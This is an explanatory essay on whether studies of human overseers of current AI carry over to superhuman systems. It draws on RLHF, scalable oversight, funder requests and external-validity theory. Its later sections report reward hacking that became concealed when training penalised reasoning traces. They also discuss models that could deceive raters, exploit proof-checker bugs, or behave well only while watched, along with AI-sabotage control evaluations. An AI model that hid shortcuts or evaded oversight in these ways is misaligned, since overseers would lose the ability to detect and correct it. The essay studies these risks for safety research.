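# Does research on people supervising today's AI apply to overseeing superhuman systems?

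## How people oversee AI, and the two claims in dispute

Oversight of an AI system means checking its outputs or actions to train, evaluate, correct or stop it. People still do much of this work. Paid raters compare a chatbot's answers, specialists test a new model before its release, and programmers review the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run on their machines. People also tire, hurry and miss things. Researchers have studied how well people oversee AI and what helps them do it better.

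Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI doubt that this research will be of much use for the systems they worry about. Their doubt rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the studies use current tools, while future systems may be far more capable than anyone who checks them. The second is that if AI systems take over the checking, it may stop mattering how well humans do it.

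### Where human judgement enters

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which such a model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with fragments of web pages. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to follow instructions. Then they ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

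The raters never see most of the answers that their choices affect. If they prefer long answers, or answers that agree with the user's stated opinion, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the finished assistant. Lambert lists both among the known biases of preference data. Developers also use automatic checks to train models on mathematics and code, so human ratings are now one of several parts of training.

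Before a model is released, developers and outside evaluators score it on questions with known answers and look for dangerous behaviour. Models now do much of the scoring, but according to Lambert, people still have to create the tests and decide which answers are right.

After release, oversight passes to the people who use the system or are responsible for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. Oversight can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects a faulty AI report, or more slowly, as when a developer notices the error rate climbing over some weeks and retrains the model.

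People supervise AI differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's assistant for writing and running programs. Newer users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. The interruptions show that these users were watching at least some of the time, but not that they caught the actions that most needed to be stopped.

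### A reviewer and three programs

Suppose a hospital pharmacist who can program reviews software an AI has written. The first piece is thirty lines long and converts a prescribed dose into a number of tablets. She reads every line, runs it on a few prescriptions whose answers she knows, and finds that it rounds the wrong way for children. Her verdict depends on her own understanding of the code, whether she is rating it to help train the AI, testing the AI before release, or approving the code for use.

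Next the AI delivers a complete ordering system of 60,000 lines. She could understand any page of the code, but she cannot read it all before the deadline. So she runs some tests, reads the parts that look risky, and asks a second AI to point out likely faults. Her verdict depends on what she checked and how much she trusts the second AI. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it would have been better to check it or use one's own judgement. If the second AI reports no faults and she approves the system without running a test that would have exposed one, she has overrelied on that AI. Possible causes include the deadline and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to neglect contrary evidence.

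Then the AI writes a program that sets doses by its own method, based on biology that no pharmacologist has worked out. Neither more time nor a more senior colleague would help her. The capability gap, which is how far the system's ability at a task exceeds its overseer's, is now very wide. Since the system also outperforms the best human experts at setting doses, it is superhuman at this task, though it need not be at any other. She could still compare how patients fare under the new and old methods, but that takes months and would probably miss a fault that harms one patient in fifty thousand.

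Researchers call the pharmacist's problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed solutions, which use AI help or structured procedures to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system. (Google DeepMind says "amplified oversight".) *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the idea behind these methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones in which human judgement is reliable. For example, the pharmacist might watch two copies of the model argue over whether the dosing method is safe, then settle only the narrow point on which they end up disagreeing. She might instead get her own AI assistant, but, as AISI points out, she could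 err by ignoring it or by following it slavishly.

### What studies of AI users measure

Researchers in two fields study people in her position. Human factors is the study of how people perform when operating and monitoring technical systems, and how to design those systems for them. Much of its evidence comes from aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Human-computer interaction (HCI) covers how people use computers more generally, and many HCI researchers now run experiments on AI assistants.

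In a typical experiment, participants work through a series of cases with an AI's advice, and the researchers know the right answers. They measure accuracy, reliance (how often a participant goes along with the AI), trust (usually by questionnaire), and the time taken. Suppose an AI tool labels 100 programs as sound or faulty and gets 80 right. A participant accepts 78 of the 80 correct labels and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. She goes along with the tool in 92 cases and gets 84 right, 78 by agreeing with it and 6 by overruling it. If she would have gotten 75 right alone, she and the tool do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. They would look for overreliance in the 14 wrong labels she accepted. Researchers can calculate these scores only if they know which programs are faulty, which is one of several reasons to doubt that the results apply to systems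 whose work no expert can check.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble among mostly normal activity. The signs have to be available, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. With the 60,000 lines, the pharmacist mostly struggles to notice the signs, whereas with the new dosing method she could have every relevant figure in front of her and not know what it meant. Gaube and colleagues also repeat a long-standing finding in the field that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching.

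### The transfer claim and the replacement claim

The transfer claim is that findings about people and current AI tools do not hold for superhuman systems. If an experiment showed that pharmacists catch more faults when the AI marks the lines it is least sure of, someone who accepts the transfer claim would see no reason to expect the same benefit when pharmacists check the new dosing method.

The replacement claim is that human performance will not matter because AI judges, which are models that rate other models' outputs, will replace human raters. Cost is part of the argument. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs roughly a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. But he expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and he notes that companies across the industry treat their human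 data as a major advantage over competitors.

The replacement claim also combines a forecast that AI will take over the judging with the inference that human performance will then stop mattering. The inference could be wrong even if the forecast is right, because people might still choose the AI judge, write its instructions and decide when to distrust it. Human performance would still matter in those tasks, even if AI did nearly all the judging, and a mistake in one of them could affect every verdict the AI judge gives.

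Either claim can be true without the other. The EU's AI Act, as Gaube and colleagues note, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Suppose this rule stays in force and covers the dosing program, and the transfer claim is true. The pharmacist must then sign off on a superhuman system, and the hospital can't learn from existing research how well she will do it. In that case the replacement claim is false, and human performance matters a great deal.

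A real case points the other way. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each command in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests, many of them apparently by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicking. Suppose that people would tire of a superhuman system's requests in the same way. The finding would transfer, but it would have no further use in that job because people would no longer be approving the requests.

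### Where models already outdo their overseers

In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* listed the lack of systems that broadly exceed human abilities as an obstacle to experiments. By late 2026, that obstacle has partly gone. Lambert reports that strong models now write better example answers for training than most human writers can provide at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. In other kinds of work, models do better than most of the people who would check their output.

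Spotting a dangerous command is one such task. Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The automated check, a classifier that allows or blocks each command, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

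This evidence is somewhat weaker because the testers had no projects of their own at stake, Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, not harmless ones that the classifier might block by mistake. Those limitations are unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point difference. But the gap probably reflects inattention more than lack of knowledge, since anyone who read the commands could see they were dangerous. Users do push back in other settings, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its single requests. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

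In mathematics, the gap affects experts too. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

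On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published it only as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for stating theorems and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. No human or AI judge had weighed the argument. The kernel accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive the writing is.

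People still had to make sure the theorem was stated correctly. Lean is flexible enough that someone could redefine the whole numbers and then "prove" a line that looks like a famous theorem but means something else. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore requires a Lean expert to confirm that any theorem not already stated in Mathlib means what its author says it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement, and volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes another Claude project, in which a team of agents produced a 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days. People set some priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line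 statement of the theorem.

The checking program can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. People began to wonder, he writes, whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of producing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers, and Breitner built one that has a formal proof of its correctness.

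People can also misjudge what a sound check covers. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result that OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They showed that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance of the code did not show that the written argument was correct.

Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a theorem can be stated briefly and exactly. For the hospital, a proof in Lean could establish that the program computes its dosing formula correctly for every possible input. But nobody knows how to state in Lean that the formula is good for patients, so the pharmacist, or an AI judge in her place, still has to decide whether it is.

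## What funders and alignment researchers have written about transfer

Among funders, Open Philanthropy has come closest to putting the transfer claim in writing. This large American grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, twice asked researchers for proposals on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. In 2021 it asked for work on human raters. In 2025 it gave raters a much smaller place and explained why many safety techniques would probably fail on superhuman systems. It did not say that this was why it gave raters a smaller place.

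### The 2021 and 2025 requests

The 2021 request offered up to $1 million per project, over up to two years, for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, making AI truthful, and interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a neural network. In their overview, Beckstead and Bergal asked for general techniques for producing good training signals where human feedback would otherwise be too difficult, expensive or slow, though they cautioned that the overview might not represent the funder's views.

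Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote the detailed call for research on human feedback. She began with a failure that people who accept the transfer claim would also expect. A capable model might enter financial contracts so complicated that raters would approve them without realizing they amounted to theft. If raters marked down everything they didn't understand, the model would be less useful, and developers who trained their models on profit alone might outcompete more careful developers.

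She suggested finding ways to help raters train models on tasks the raters can't do themselves, such as explaining economics accurately when they know no economics, or translating into a language they don't speak. Her suggestions included splitting a hard judgement into easier questions and using automatic checks to discard ratings that were probably wrong. She also proposed training a model on ratings that people gave after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether its answers satisfied people who had thought for five hours. This would be a small transfer experiment that used extra thinking time as a substitute for extra expertise.

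Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* had a budget of roughly $40 million and covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and said applicants in three areas would face a high bar. The area closest to human judgement, "reward hacking of human oversight", was in neither group. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Here, people give the score, and the model learns to exploit their mistakes.

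In a guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy said it preferred studies in which models actually exploit raters' errors to studies that only observe the errors. By that standard, an experiment that counts the faults pharmacists miss in AI-written code would make a weaker application than one that trains a model on the pharmacists' approval and finds that it writes more of the faults they miss. One possible argument for this preference, which Open Philanthropy did not give, is that the faults may be specific to those pharmacists and that model, while the tendency of training to increase the faults people miss could apply to other people and models.

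One of the starred areas, control evaluations, also included work on human performance. In these tests, one team makes an AI try to sabotage its developers while another team tries to catch it or limit the damage. The guide's suggested projects include measuring how well human auditing works as a safeguard, so the funder still welcomed studies of human overseers in 2025, even in an area it especially liked.

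Open Philanthropy's request comes closest to the transfer claim when it argues for techniques that could work on superintelligence. It says that most techniques that might make early advanced AI safe rely on "the AI being unable to completely outsmart us" and on its being too short-sighted to pursue long-term goals. A sufficiently capable system could deceive the raters in RLHF, or learn to distinguish a test from a real opportunity to cause harm. Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing technique would still work, and it asked for fundamental research that would let people predict how a model will act in new settings.

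Open Philanthropy's argument is about whether a technique keeps working, while the transfer claim is about whether a finding stays true. Suppose experiments showed that raters approve more false answers as models become more persuasive. If that finding held for superhuman systems, it would be a reason to expect RLHF to fail on them. In that case, the research would transfer even though the technique broke down. The transfer claim follows from Open Philanthropy's argument only if the way people misjudge weaker systems is weak evidence of how they will misjudge stronger ones, and the request does not include that premise.

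Nor do the stars and daggers follow relevance to superhuman systems very closely. Two of the three areas with daggers were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The favourites included jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, and backdoors that researchers hide in current models to see whether safety training removes them. Findings about those would have to transfer as well. (Another favourite, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, fits the call for fundamental research better.)

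Open Philanthropy excluded one kind of jailbreak research because it expected the results to go out of date. It wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases in which the model merely blunders, because it expected blunders to disappear as developers made models more capable. This argument about transfer concerns the failings of models, and the guide's criteria for work on human oversight contain no equivalent.

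### Other explanations for what gets funded

The 2025 request gives a simpler explanation for its choice of areas, which Open Philanthropy said were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not meant as a list of the most important ones. If the evaluators knew more about machine learning than about human factors, they could have chosen much the same areas even if they all expected findings about people to transfer. The formal rules allowed studies of people. Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that might plausibly apply to them, and grants could pay for companies that generate human data.

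Given its methods, the funder could also have other reasons for passing over human-participant studies. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, can work with the funder's technical team. Under a mentor's guidance, they may review the literature, consult outside experts and then draft a section of a future request. They also assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A grantmaker might think human-participant studies are important and fully transferable, but still not fund them because psychologists and HCI researchers already have other sources of money.

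In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote mostly about moving faster and being short of staff. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes planning for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon. The funder took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), its staff expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from their main donor, Good Ventures. But they had closed a request for proposals because they didn't have enough people to run it while also seeking out founders for new organisations. A proposal to study human overseers could go unfunded for the same reason, without anyone assessing its merits.

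Coefficient Giving has a programme for finding founders, which *Project Tailwind* (2026) presents as a way to solve problems that nobody is currently responsible for. *About Project Tailwind* gives aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators as examples of what AI lacks. The comparison is about institutions and doesn't address whether human factors findings about pilots and autopilots would apply to people overseeing AI.

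Other funders describe their aims just as broadly. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants that can reach $5 million or more for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which will make fast, early-stage grants and accept that some projects will fail. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* summarises the approaches of several smaller funders, mainly by how quickly and how much they give.

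None of these funders has publicly said that it refused a grant because the findings would not transfer to superhuman systems. Funders seldom publish their reasons for turning down individual applicants, so some may have used the argument privately. The claim that they reject human-participant studies for this reason is therefore an inference.

### Cotra's argument for practising early

Alignment researchers have argued about transfer more openly than funders have. In March 2021, several months before the first request, Cotra proposed that researchers practise on what she called narrowly superhuman models. She was speaking for herself, and wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise such work and was not yet seeking applications for it.

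Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training data included an enormous amount of text about illness, and it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

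Cotra used "superhuman" to mean only that a model could outdo some large group of people, such as the crowd workers who rated it. Good doctors could still outdo the model, so non-experts could supervise it while doctors scored the result, an arrangement she called sandwiching. Cotra saw this as a small version of the eventual problem of supervising models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. She hoped that researchers, like engineers who learn by building prototypes, would first encounter serious problems, such as deception, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

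Cotra argued explicitly for transfer to the stage when no doctor would be able to score the result. Suppose a set of tools helps novices judge as well as more capable people, works in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, and contains no leaked expert knowledge. She saw no particular reason for such tools to stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Most of the research could happen while experts could still check it.

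The argument covers only a small step beyond the best humans. Cotra thought that with much stronger systems, people would find it too hard to tell even whether the outcomes were acceptable, since an AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure them. She was also very uncertain how much the work would help against a model that behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, then causes a disaster once it is free to. She guessed that milder versions of this behaviour would appear first and that researchers could study those.

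Cotra did not think ordinary human feedback would be enough. In the Cold Takes *Appendices* to a 2022 essay, she expected AI systems to take over eventually if developers kept training more and more powerful models with human feedback and automated rewards, even if they tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that RLHF probably won't scale to superhuman models because humans won't be able to supervise them reliably. He said that people working on the problem widely acknowledged this. Cotra saw the expected failure of ordinary feedback as a reason to study human raters and find out what would make their feedback better.

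### What the critics objected to

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, commented on a draft. One of them, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected to generalizing from experiments in which experts can check the result to a world where nobody can. He named several conditions that might hold during an experiment but not later. The model might be too weak to understand its overseers' psychology in detail. Training might put only light pressure on it to find answers they will approve. And the situations it meets in testing might resemble those in training, whereas a superhuman system could change the world enough to end that resemblance.

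Any of these conditions could be the reason a method worked. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list them instead of letting readers conclude that the problem was solved. Researchers who run human-participant studies can list some of them, such as how much information the model had about its raters and how long it had trained on their approval. Others can then repeat the study with more of both and see whether the result still holds.

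Yudkowsky wanted the work to continue. He wrote that he would approach other funders, and might have MIRI pay, if Open Philanthropy did not fund a proposal in this area that looked as good as OpenAI's earlier study of training a model to summarise text from human preferences. His larger complaint was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was "thinking". He had more hope for methods that find a model's medical knowledge and get the model to use it than for methods that only reward or penalise its answers.

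Evan Hubinger expected that people trying to make GPT-3 useful for medicine would spend most of their time on medicine-specific engineering, an objection that had little to do with the capability gap. He preferred that they work directly on getting a model to tell people everything it knows. Cotra replied that a project framed around honesty would probably end up correcting errors that humans can easily notice, and she wanted tasks where the model could add to what people know. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, though he still worried about useless product engineering.

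The harshest response came from a commenter on the published post, who called any version that judged its success entirely by human feedback "completely and totally doomed". Training on people's approval favours outputs that look good to people, whether or not they are good. The projects that failed in this way might therefore also produce the demonstrations that most impress investors and other engineers.

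This objection is about how researchers score a project, so it doesn't apply to most studies with human participants, which score people against known answers. The commenter made an exception for sandwiching for a similar reason, provided that the experts weren't involved in the training, and Cotra agreed with that condition. Even so, the commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress.

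When Cotra answered that nobody knew yet how hard the problem was, the commenter appealed to long experience with human experts. A business owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually end up with a much better contract than an owner who knows no law and has to rely on a lawyer, because the same person knows both what the business needs and how to write it down. The commenter gave similar examples from software design and mortgage sales. The pessimism therefore depends on findings about people supervising people, and is justified only if they carry over to AI. Someone who argues this way can't also hold that studies of human overseers are irrelevant to stronger systems.

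Another commenter doubted that sandwiching could work for moral questions. Crowd workers and experts may disagree about abortion, for example, without either group being mistaken. In that case, matching the experts' answers would not show that the crowd workers had supervised the model well.

### Reasons to study people anyway

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI risks as serious as human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. Human-robot interaction, which is about designing how people and machines work together, got 6 out of 10. Only interpretability, accountability, and computational social choice (using algorithms to make group decisions) scored higher. Critch also gave human-robot interaction 7 out of 10 for educational value, meaning how much studying it helps someone think about extinction risks. Only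 research on the foundations of agency scored higher on that measure.

A person working with a robot can't consciously keep track of everything the robot might sense or do. According to Critch, this "crucially mirrors" the relationship between humanity and future AI, which will probably change more of the world than people can follow. The similarity is only partial, because a robot arm can have too many possible movements for anyone to picture and still have no understanding of the person beside it. An experiment with the arm therefore doesn't test what happens when a machine outwits a person. Critch gave the field a high score for helpfulness because he thought moving into it would make AI researchers think more often about real people and their vulnerabilities. That benefit doesn't require any particular finding to hold for superhuman systems. He also warned that people can use the field's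 results to deceive.

Critch gave preference learning, the study of how AI can learn what people want, only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Companies already had strong commercial motives to do this research, and he thought progress on it would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on international treaties. Neither reason concerns whether research on human feedback transfers to superhuman systems.

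UK AISI explicitly asks for research on the limitations of human overseers. It launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. When it announced the first 60 grants, it put total funding at £27 million, which covers alignment research of all kinds. It also warned that methods that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow", which is much the same worry as Open Philanthropy's.

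In the programme's cognitive science agenda, AISI asks for research on systematic human error, meaning mistakes that push ratings in a consistent direction, so that collecting more ratings doesn't average them out. The agenda draws on a 2019 call by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell for social scientists to work on AI safety. AISI assumes a capability gap, in which the model knows more about the task than its raters or any AI assistants they have. It also assumes that the quality of an answer is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it right away.

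Within those assumptions, AISI asks whether training should give more weight to confident raters, and whether raters should discuss an answer before they score it. It also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings. Laypeople can sometimes judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone or crispness, and AISI wants to know if anything similar works for AI. It describes these questions as mechanism design, the study of rules that lead imperfect participants to a good collective result. It sees representative democracy as an example of the same problem.

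Pooling several raters' judgements shows how a result of this kind could transfer or fail to. Suppose three raters each judge an answer correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, so a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. If a more capable system writes answers so misleading that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. If the raters always make the same mistakes, voting makes no difference. The same formula would apply to a superhuman system, but someone still has to measure how accurate raters are when they judge it and whether they make the same mistakes. Experiments with deliberately misleading answers could begin to measure both now.

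AISI also wants researchers to run scalable oversight methods with human participants. One reason is that people can stand in for language models that aren't yet capable enough to carry out the procedure, though this will matter less as models improve. Another is that these methods depend on small changes in the input not producing drastically different results, and AISI notes that theorists may be unable to prove that they don't. It therefore proposes making small changes and measuring how much the results change when people take part. It knew of no earlier work on this question.

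## Why findings from weaker systems might not carry over

The reasons that funders and researchers give for the transfer claim fit into four premises:

1. People detect fewer of a system's errors as the capability gap grows.
2. Training favours whatever outputs the judge approves, including wrong ones.
3. Capable systems may behave differently when someone is observing them.
4. Without an answer key, nobody can measure whether oversight works.

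If the first three are true, people will probably do worse at overseeing a superhuman system than they did in the experiments. If the fourth is true, nobody will find out how much worse. The experiments could still be useful, because they might help predict the ways in which people will do worse.

### What it takes to carry a result over

A finding has external validity if it holds outside the study that produced it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the mathematics of one version of this problem, which they call transportability. In this version, researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know what the effect would be in another, where they can only observe people.

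Suppose researchers in Los Angeles test a treatment and estimate its effect for each age group. They want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, they can take the effect for each age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age z

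Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and "do" means the experimenter assigns the treatment. The star marks New York. The first term on the right comes from the Los Angeles experiment and the second from New York's population records.

This works for age because age itself changes how people respond. Now suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers know only people's language skills, which differ between the cities. New Yorkers might differ in age, in which case the effect of the treatment changes too. Or they might be the same age but have picked up their language skills earlier in life, in which case the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. The same data fit both explanations, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ, which they can't learn from the statistics alone. If the two cities had no causes in common, the Los Angeles experiment would be no use in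 New York.

The four premises are what writing on external validity calls "threats", meaning things that could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most of this writing lists threats and rarely gives the assumptions that would justify carrying a result over. They write that people look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they spell out their assumptions.

In AI oversight, kinds of fault take the place of age groups. Suppose pharmacists reviewing AI-written programs catch 80% of rounding faults but only 40% of interaction faults, in which two parts of a program work separately but not together. If half the faults are of each kind, the pharmacists catch 60% overall. If 10% of a newer AI's faults are rounding faults and 90% are interaction faults, and the catch rate for each kind stays the same, they should catch 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%, or 44%.

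That prediction assumes that the pharmacists catch each kind of fault as well as before, that the newer AI makes no other kinds, and that somebody has measured the new mix. At least two of these assumptions fail for the program that sets doses using unknown biology, because a mistake in the biology is a kind of fault that no study has included, and nobody can count such mistakes.

### Do people catch fewer errors as the gap grows?

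The first premise is hard to dispute in extreme cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. They argue that people could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They also argue that earlier experiments with people supervising current models left out the main challenges that superhuman models may bring.

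When the capability gap between overseer and system is smaller, its effect depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. The effect of the gap varied widely between games, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge.

A more capable system may also make fewer errors, which matters as much to the hospital as the share its pharmacists catch. Suppose one AI gets 20 in 100 prescriptions wrong and the pharmacists catch 60% of the errors, so 8 reach patients. A better AI gets 5 wrong and they catch only 20%, so 4 reach patients. Patients are safer even though the pharmacists have become much worse at oversight, as long as the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones. This doesn't hold if the AI is trying to cause harm, because its errors then don't become rarer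 as it gets more capable.

Even if people catch fewer errors as current models improve, expecting the trend to continue with superhuman systems means assuming that it carries over. This assumption is modest, since only the direction of the trend has to carry over, not its size.

### Training against an imperfect judge

The second premise requires only that the judge makes mistakes and the system gets more than one try, so it can hold without a capability gap.

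Suppose a judge catches 60% of wrong answers, and an AI that can't solve a problem keeps submitting attempts until one passes. The judge has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of catching five wrong attempts in a row, so a wrong answer passes within five attempts about 92% of the time. With a judge who catches 99% of wrong answers, that figure falls to about 5%, but over a hundred attempts it rises to about 63%.

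Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if the attempts are independent, meaning that whether the judge rejects one attempt doesn't affect her chances of rejecting the next. Suppose the AI makes the same mistake five times in different words, and the judge either understands that mistake or doesn't. If she catches it once, she catches it every time, so the chance that some attempt passes stays at 40%. Most real cases probably fall between 40% and 92%. If the AI learns from each rejection what to change, the chance could be higher than 92%.

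The calculation also assumes that every attempt is wrong. If some are right, retrying gives them more chances to pass too. If the attempts are independent, the first answer to pass is no more likely to be wrong than one that passed on a single try. Retrying does the most harm when the AI can't find a right answer and giving no answer would have been safer.

Reinforcement learning also involves many attempts, and it changes the AI so that it makes the successful kinds more often. In the pharmacists' case, 20% of rounding faults and 60% of interaction faults get past them. Suppose each new version of the AI makes the two kinds of fault in the proportions in which they got past the pharmacists the last time. The pharmacists' results would then be:

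| Version of the AI | Rounding faults | Interaction faults | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 44% |

The pharmacists still spot each kind of fault as well as before, but their overall rate falls, and with more rounds it would approach 40%. Someone could predict this fall by measuring the new mix of faults if they knew the pharmacists' rate for each kind, but not if they knew only that pharmacists catch 60% of the first version's faults.

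Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. A long trial finds that cholesterol level predicts heart disease, so drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. Because people are now changing cholesterol directly, researchers have to reassess how well a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease. A rater's approval is similarly a stand-in for an answer's quality. People may mostly approve good answers before training, but approval may no longer indicate quality once developers train a model to win it.

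In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training changed how much an overseer could detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (forms of reward hacking) had accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

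During the run, the model discussed shortcuts 61% less, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning. But the features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

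The model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts in its reasoning at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. An overseer who counted only these mentions would have thought that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

This was a small run that was not part of any production model, and the penalty did not come from human raters. It therefore supports the second premise as a claim about training, but gives no figure for how well people would do. (Other researchers have found that training on human approval can teach models to mislead human raters.)

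Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood thinks this makes the reasoning a much less reliable sign of whether the model intends to misbehave.

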